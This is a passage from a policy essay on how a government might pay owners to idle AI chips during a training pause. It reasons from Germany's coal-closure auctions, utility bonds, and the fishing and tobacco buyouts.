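In a reverse auction, sellers compete by asking for less money. Germany used one to close hard-coal plants and some small plants burning lignite, a lower-grade coal. Each owner bid the payment per megawatt it would accept to stop burning coal, and each winner received the amount it bid. The federal network regulator capped bids at €165,000 per megawatt (Bundesnetzagentur, *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity*, 2020). When it received more offers than it needed, it divided each bid by the plant's average past carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt and accepted the lowest results first.

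Suppose one plant asks for €60,000 per megawatt and has emitted 3,000 tons a year for each megawatt, while another asks for €90,000 and has emitted 6,000. The first costs €20 per ton of yearly emissions and the second €15, so the second wins despite its higher price per megawatt. Because the formula uses past emissions, an owner can't improve its position by burning more coal just before the auction.

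In the first round, the regulator sought 4 gigawatts and accepted 11 bids totaling 4.8 gigawatts, according to Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure*. Prices ranged from €6,047 to €150,000 per megawatt and averaged €66,259, far below the cap, for a total of about €317 million. One winner was Vattenfall's 1,600-megawatt Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015 and cost roughly €3 billion. At the highest accepted price, the plant would have received €240 million. Its owner accepted a small fraction of the construction cost, presumably because it expected to earn little by keeping the plant open. A payment based on book value would have been many times larger.

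The second round had a lower cap, €155,000, and again drew more bids than the regulator needed. It was open to plants in southern Germany, which the first round had excluded, and the regulator adjusted the ranking for plants that the grid needed, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021).

In the third round too few owners took part, so every valid bid won. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) reports winning bids from zero to the cap of €155,000 per megawatt, with an average of €102,799. That average was 55 percent higher than in the first round, even though the cap was lower. The seventh and last round was also undersubscribed, with bids for about 280 of the 542 megawatts on offer, according to Clean Energy Wire. The law had lowered the cap again by then, so winners got €45,000 to €85,000 per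 megawatt. Owners who held out also risked a later closure order without compensation, so they had a reason to bid while money was available. The seven rounds covered about 10.7 gigawatts in total.

An auction for compute could rank bids by the yearly payment requested per H100 of computing power, counting only capacity registered before the cut-off date. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the $100 billion in the example would buy about 3.2 million of them. The lost rent would be roughly $6,800 per chip in the first idle year, and bids could be capped at that amount. Owners would ask for more if they had plenty of other work for their chips and accept less if they had none, so the government wouldn't have to estimate each company's loss.

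An auction needs more sellers than the buyer requires, but a pause would need nearly every chip owner to sell. When Germany closed half of its plants, it got roughly half of the benefit. But by Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s left outside the deal could reach the treaty's training limit in about 12 days. Owners who knew the government had to have their chips would all bid the maximum, as some bidders did in Germany's third round.

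An auction can't bring about a pause by itself. A law or treaty would have to stop the training, whether or not chip owners liked the price they were offered. An auction could still be useful afterwards, when owners of chips that had been used for training were competing for a limited amount of permitted work. The government could then buy out some of these owners, starting with those who asked for the least.

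## Who would repay bonds issued for idle compute

Whatever a government paid for idle chips, someone would have to supply the money. The coal states got theirs from bond investors and left electricity customers to repay it, which works because of five things that are true of a regulated utility:

1. Customers already owe the plant's undepreciated balance, plus a return on it.
2. They can't easily leave, because they need the utility's wires.
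3. They buy nearly as much electricity when the charge rises.
4. A regulator has checked the cost.
5. The state can make bondholders a promise that courts will enforce.

Compute does worse than coal on all five, though some gaps are easier to close than others. The reasoning below is by analogy with coal, and the dollar figures are illustrative.

### A debt that doesn't exist yet

When Consumers Energy refinanced Karn, its customers were choosing between two ways of paying a bill they already owed. Nobody owes a similar bill for AI chips. If customers stop renting them, the owner takes the loss, as the owner of a merchant coal plant does.

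Bonds for idle compute would therefore create a new debt instead of reducing the cost of an existing one. Eight-year bonds save coal customers about $7.9 million on every $100 million. If the same bonds were used to compensate chip owners, whoever repaid the bonds would be about $92 million worse off, because they would otherwise pay nothing, so the bonds could not pass Michigan's present-value test.

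Some debts already exist, such as the payments CoreWeave's customers have contracted to make. But those customers could negotiate their own way out, as Consumers Energy tried to do with Palisades. The other possible debtor is the federal government, which would owe chip owners compensation if a court treated an order to switch the chips off as a taking. Taxpayers would then have a debt to refinance, but the Treasury already borrows cheaply without such bonds.

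A buyout could still be a good idea, because a pause that prevented a disaster could be worth far more than it cost. But cheap borrowing wouldn't add to that benefit.

The lack of an audit is a smaller problem, because inspectors can count chips and accountants can check invoices. But Michigan's commission could draw on years of rate cases, while a government acting quickly would have no earlier reviews to use.

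### A charge for $40 billion

The owner in the earlier example lost $40 billion of book value during a two-year pause. Ten-year bonds for that amount at 5.5 percent would cost about $5.3 billion a year to repay, or $53 billion in total. If a charge on AI services repaid the bonds, it would come to 2.7 percent of yearly sales of $200 billion, or 5.3 percent if the pause cut those sales in half.

Those percentages are plausible. Consumers Energy's *April 2026 Monthly Servicer's Certificate* (2026) puts the Karn charge at 2.0 percent of everything the utility billed that month. But AI customers would respond differently from electricity customers. S&P Global Ratings' *The Rationale Behind U.S. Utility Securitization And Reasons For Recent Growth* (2024) says its ratings are based partly on "the necessity of the service provided", meaning the delivery of electricity. Some companies may come to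 need AI as much as they need electricity, but they don't need to buy it from a particular supplier.

Michigan's true-up protects bondholders as long as customers stay. The next table shows the charge needed to raise $5.3 billion a year if each percentage point of the charge reduced sales by a fixed share.

| Sales lost per point of charge | Charge on $200 billion of sales | Charge on $100 billion of sales |
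|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 3% | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| 5% | 3.1% | no charge is high enough |

In the bottom right-hand case, a 5.3 percent charge reduces sales by about 27 percent and raises only $3.9 billion. The true-up then increases the charge to 7.2 percent, which raises $4.6 billion from a still smaller market. Collections peak at $5.0 billion, when the charge is 10 percent and half the sales are gone. Any further increase in the charge reduces collections.

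A loss of 5 percent per point would be implausibly high for electricity, but it is more believable for a service that customers can buy from a foreign company with a few days' work. The table suggests that the danger is greatest when a pause has already shrunk the market.

The example is also small next to what the largest companies are spending. If a pause idled $500 billion of chips of the same age, the loss would be $200 billion and the yearly payment $26.5 billion. The payment would equal 13 percent of sales if sales were $200 billion, or 27 percent if they were $100 billion. Charges that high would probably worry the rating agencies. Moody's (2023) listed a "relatively high" charge and possible shortfalls in collections as credit challenges even for a set of New York utility bonds with a captive customer base.

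### Who could be made to pay

**Buyers of AI services** are the nearest equivalent of ratepayers. If the charge applied only to data centers in the United States, providers would serve their customers from abroad. A charge on sales to American customers, wherever the computing happens, would be enforceable against any large provider with offices and bank accounts in the country. But a multinational could avoid the charge by buying through a foreign subsidiary. A company with its own chips could avoid it by running a downloaded model, much as Michigan customers avoid the Karn charge by generating their own power.

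Sellers could also relabel what they sell. It may be unclear, for example, whether a word processor with a built-in assistant is an AI service. Tobacco taxes show how much such labels can matter. Pipe tobacco has a lower federal tax than similar roll-your-own tobacco, and GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025) estimates that equal rates could raise at least $1.5 billion more over five years.

The charge would be only loosely fair. Buyers benefited while the chips ran, but people who stopped buying before the charge began also benefited and would not have to pay. A hospital that used an existing model to read scans would pay because other companies could no longer train new models.

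**Companies still operating compute** would be fewer and easier to bill, but a charge per chip would encourage them to move hardware abroad or rent it there. This would be easy if the pause covered only the United States, and harder under the chip register and transfer approvals in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

Whether these companies should pay depends on how the pause affects them. If idle chips leave the market, the remaining operators can charge more, and it is reasonable to ask them for some of that gain. If those chips switch to permitted work instead, the remaining operators lose money too.

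Many of the companies repaying the bonds would also receive the proceeds. A company that owned 30 percent of the idle chips and made 30 percent of the permitted sales would receive $12 billion, then repay it with about $4 billion of interest, so for that company the buyout would be a loan. On balance, money would go from companies that mostly serve existing models to companies that mostly train new ones, which are an odd group to reward.

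Bonds repaid by **electricity customers** would probably be the safest, because these customers can't easily leave, their demand is steady, and many states already have laws for customer-backed bonds. But they are also the hardest group to justify charging, since most households neither own the chips nor caused the pause. Each state would need a new law, because the existing ones cover utilities' costs. Large users could still avoid some of the charge by generating their own power.

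A pause could, however, leave customers owing money on power plants that utilities built for data centers. Those balances would be much like Karn's, and the ordinary bonds would suit them well.

**Taxpayers** are arguably the right group to repay the bonds if a pause is meant to protect everyone. People rarely emigrate over a tax of this size, and the government can spread the cost by income. Companies can shift some profits abroad, but the federal government has many other taxes to draw on. The objection is that the money would go to the shareholders and lenders of some of the richest companies in the world. Paying these companies less than the book value of their idle compute, and nothing for losing their lead over rivals, would partly answer that objection.

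### What a federal promise is worth

A state could charge its own residents for AI services, but buyers and sellers could shift their business to another state, so a workable charge would almost certainly need a federal law. Michigan's pledge has force because the Constitution's Contracts Clause restricts states from impairing contracts, but the clause gives bondholders no protection against Congress, as the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Contract Clause* explains.

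Holders of a federal promise have to rely mainly on the Fifth Amendment, which requires due process and compensation when the government takes property. The leading case, *Lynch v. United States* (1934), concerned insurance that the government sold to members of the armed forces during the First World War. In 1933 Congress repealed the laws behind some of the policies. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the policies were contracts and therefore property, and that Congress couldn't cancel them to save money.

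The decision has gaps that would worry an investor. Congress may withdraw a "gratuity", such as a pension, at any time. It may also withdraw its consent to be sued, even if that consent helped persuade people to sign the contract. The Court left open the possibility that Congress could override a contract under some "paramount power", and the government might try that argument to defend a law passed in an AI emergency.

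Investors who sued over a repealed AI charge and won might still get only damages, not the return of the charge. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings and loan associations to take over failing ones by letting them count goodwill, an intangible asset, toward their required capital. Congress ended that treatment in 1989. The Supreme Court did not settle whether the government was liable until 1996, when it held in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* that the government owed damages for breaking its agreements. The new rules stayed in force. If Congress abolished an AI charge, bondholders could likewise lose a steady income and have to spend years suing for damages.

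Such lawsuits sometimes win damages. In 2014 an appeals court held that the government owed a Sacramento utility $53.2 million for failing to collect nuclear waste as a contract required, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Sacramento Municipal Utility District v. United States* (2014).

A promise that appears only in a statute is weaker. In 2009 Congress offered to cover 35 percent of the interest on Build America Bonds, a type of local government bond. Local power agencies issued over $4 billion of them. From 2013, automatic budget cuts known as sequestration reduced the Treasury's payments. The agencies sued and lost in the Federal Circuit's *Indiana Municipal Power Agency v. United States* (2023), which held that the statute hadn't created a contract. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November, according to Kutak Rock's *Build America Bond Update* (2024). The promise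 behind a compute buyout should therefore be in a signed contract.

If taxpayers will repay the money, a special bond seems to add little. A bond with the government's full backing would be about as safe as ordinary Treasury debt but probably harder to trade. A bond backed only by an AI charge would be riskier. If it paid 5.5 percent when the Treasury could borrow at 5, the extra payments on $40 billion would be about $127 million a year, or $1.3 billion over ten years.

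States have a better reason for the complication. A bill from the Oregon Legislature (2023) specifies that utility bonds are "not a public debt", so the state can help a utility borrow without lending its own credit. Congress could more simply have the Treasury borrow the money and then collect a levy from industry to repay it. It has done something similar for fishing boats.

### Fishing boats that paid for their rivals to leave

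After the government declared the West Coast groundfish fishery an economic disaster in 2000, Congress authorized $46 million to shrink the fleet. It provided $10 million outright and lent the rest. Owners bid in a reverse auction, and the program permanently removed 91 vessels and 239 permits for $45.7 million, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*. The owners who stayed repay the loan through a fee on their catch, which the first buyer of the fish deducts from their payment and sends to the government.

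The fee began at 3.5 to 5 percent of the value of the catch, close to the range in the compute example, and was a burden for some fishermen. Giuseppe Pennisi, who trawls out of San Francisco, said that relief from the loan could be "the difference between fishing and staying tied up", according to Monterey Bay Fisheries Trust's *West Coast fishermen score a big win with federal buyback loan relief*.

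Part of the burden was the government's fault. Interest started accruing in March 2004, but fishermen had no way to pay until September 2005, and the delay added $3.8 million to a loan of about $36 million (Saving Seafood, 2020). In 2020 the government cut the principal by $5.9 million.

The loan is nevertheless being repaid. It had seven parts, and the six smaller ones, covering crab and shrimp, were paid off by 2017. The groundfish part had fallen from $28.4 million to $9.8 million by March 2023, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program Sub-loan Balances* (2023). The fisheries agency recalculates the fee to repay the loan within thirty years, which is essentially a true-up. It found that 3.5 percent would collect more than it needed in 2025 and cut the fee to 2.25 percent (NMFS).

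This is easier in fishing than it would be for compute because the boats need federal permits to catch these fish, so they can't take their business abroad. The payers also gain directly from the buyout, since fewer boats compete for the catch. Before lending money to buy out one unused permit in Alaska in 2012, the government held a vote among the fishing businesses that would repay the loan, and all 32 valid votes were in favor, according to NOAA Fisheries. A vote among AI companies would be a good test of whether they thought a compute buyout was worth paying for.

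### Cigarette makers who paid tobacco farmers

The tobacco buyout of 2004 was about two hundred times as large, at about $9.6 billion. Since 1938 the government had supported tobacco prices by limiting how much farmers could sell. The right to sell a given weight, called a quota, had become valuable property that owners could rent out. When Congress abolished the system, it paid quota owners $7 a pound and growers $3 a pound in ten yearly installments, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Long-Lived Tobacco Program To End*.

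Manufacturers and importers paid for it through a quarterly levy based on their share of the US market. The U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture* includes two safeguards that would suit a compute fund. If the levy brought in too little, the Department of Agriculture had to collect more. A federal agency could also advance the money, which had to be repaid with interest from the levy.

The tobacco levy was about five cents a pack in 2005, according to Brown (2013), in *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program*. It covered imports and six classes of product, from cigarettes to chewing tobacco, so smokers couldn't avoid it by switching to a foreign brand. That seems the best model for an AI charge, although imported cigarettes are easier for customs officers to detect than AI services run on foreign computers.

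Recipients who wanted their money at once could sell their remaining payments to a bank, and by 2012 they had sold about a third of the payments. In late 2005, someone due $1,000 a year for nine more years could get roughly $7,470. Brown puts the implied interest rate at about 4 percent, close to what the Treasury paid on ten-year debt. Tobacco farmers could therefore get cash up front at a low rate, which is much of what coal bonds offer a utility, without a special-purpose issuer.

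The buyout moved people out of tobacco farming quickly. *The Post-Buyout Experience*, by Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra, reports that the number of tobacco farms fell by more than half within a year. But farmers were free to keep growing tobacco, and many who quit were close to retirement. A compute owner who took the money and went on training models would defeat the purpose of a pause.

Manufacturers challenged in court how the department divided the levy among products, and lost (South Carolina Law Review's *Philip Morris USA, Inc. v. Vilsack*). An importer that hadn't paid the levy also lost in court, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *New York Federal Court Upholds Government's Imposition of Tobacco Buy-Out Assessments* (2011).

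The most useful case for compute is the Eleventh Circuit's *Swisher International, Inc. v. Schafer* (2008). Swisher, a cigar maker, had bought less than 1 percent of its tobacco through the old program but expected to pay more than $100 million toward ending it. The court held that a duty to pay money isn't a taking and upheld the levy, largely because it fell on companies currently selling tobacco. It contrasted the levy with the one in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), where the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not constitutionally charge a company for retired miners' health care decades after the company had left the coal business.

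A charge on current AI sales would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than a charge for past training of large models. But it would also be easier to avoid, because a company can stop selling.

Cigarette makers' settlement with the states over the health costs of smoking let them cut some of their other payments by a dollar for every dollar they spent on a buyout. AI companies would have no similar offset.

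The last installment was subject to the same budget cuts as the Build America Bonds, even though the industry had supplied the money. Officials first planned to withhold up to 7.2 percent. Recipients got about 95 percent in early 2014 and had to wait until after October 1 for the rest, according to the Associated Press (2014).

### Collecting the money before a pause

The strongest design seems to be a fund that compute owners pay into while business is good. During a pause, the fund would make standby payments for chips verified to be idle. It wouldn't need bonds, at least at first, and it wouldn't depend on raising a charge just as sales collapsed.

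If the four largest spenders contributed 1 percent of their investment, they would raise about $7.3 billion a year and reach $40 billion in five and a half years. At 3 percent, they would reach it in less than two years. The companies would pass some of this cost on to customers, but those that built more would pay more, which is fairer than charging the public for their expansion.

The fund shouldn't promise to repay full book value. For the $10 billion data center with a 30 percent chance of becoming worthless, that promise is worth $3 billion. If the company could get it by contributing 3 percent, or $300 million, the fund would encourage the construction that makes a pause expensive. The fund should pay out only what it holds, divided among the owners of eligible chips. With $40 billion in the fund and $200 billion in losses, each owner would get 20 cents per dollar lost. That might keep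 some lenders from failing, but it would do little to win over an owner who opposed the pause.

An outside trustee should hold the money under signed contracts, given what happened to the last tobacco payment. The rules would also have to define a pause precisely, or owners would claim payment whenever demand dropped.

The biggest weakness is that all the claims would arrive together, because a pause would idle everyone's chips at once. Ordinary insurance works because most houses don't burn down in the same year. The federal fund that insured savings and loan deposits ran into this problem. It held $4.55 billion in 1985, when regulators estimated that closing the insolvent institutions would cost $15.8 billion. Regulators couldn't afford the closures, so they offered the goodwill concessions instead, and by 1988 the fund was insolvent by more than $50 billion.

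Congress could cover a shortfall with a Treasury advance, as the tobacco law allowed, and repay it through a levy on AI sales once training resumed. The advance would pay for an early pause even if the fund held little money. But it would give the companies a debt to lobby against, and the $5.9 million cut to the fishing loan suggests that Congress can be persuaded to reduce such debts. If the pause lasted for decades, the levy might never raise enough, and taxpayers would be left with the debt.
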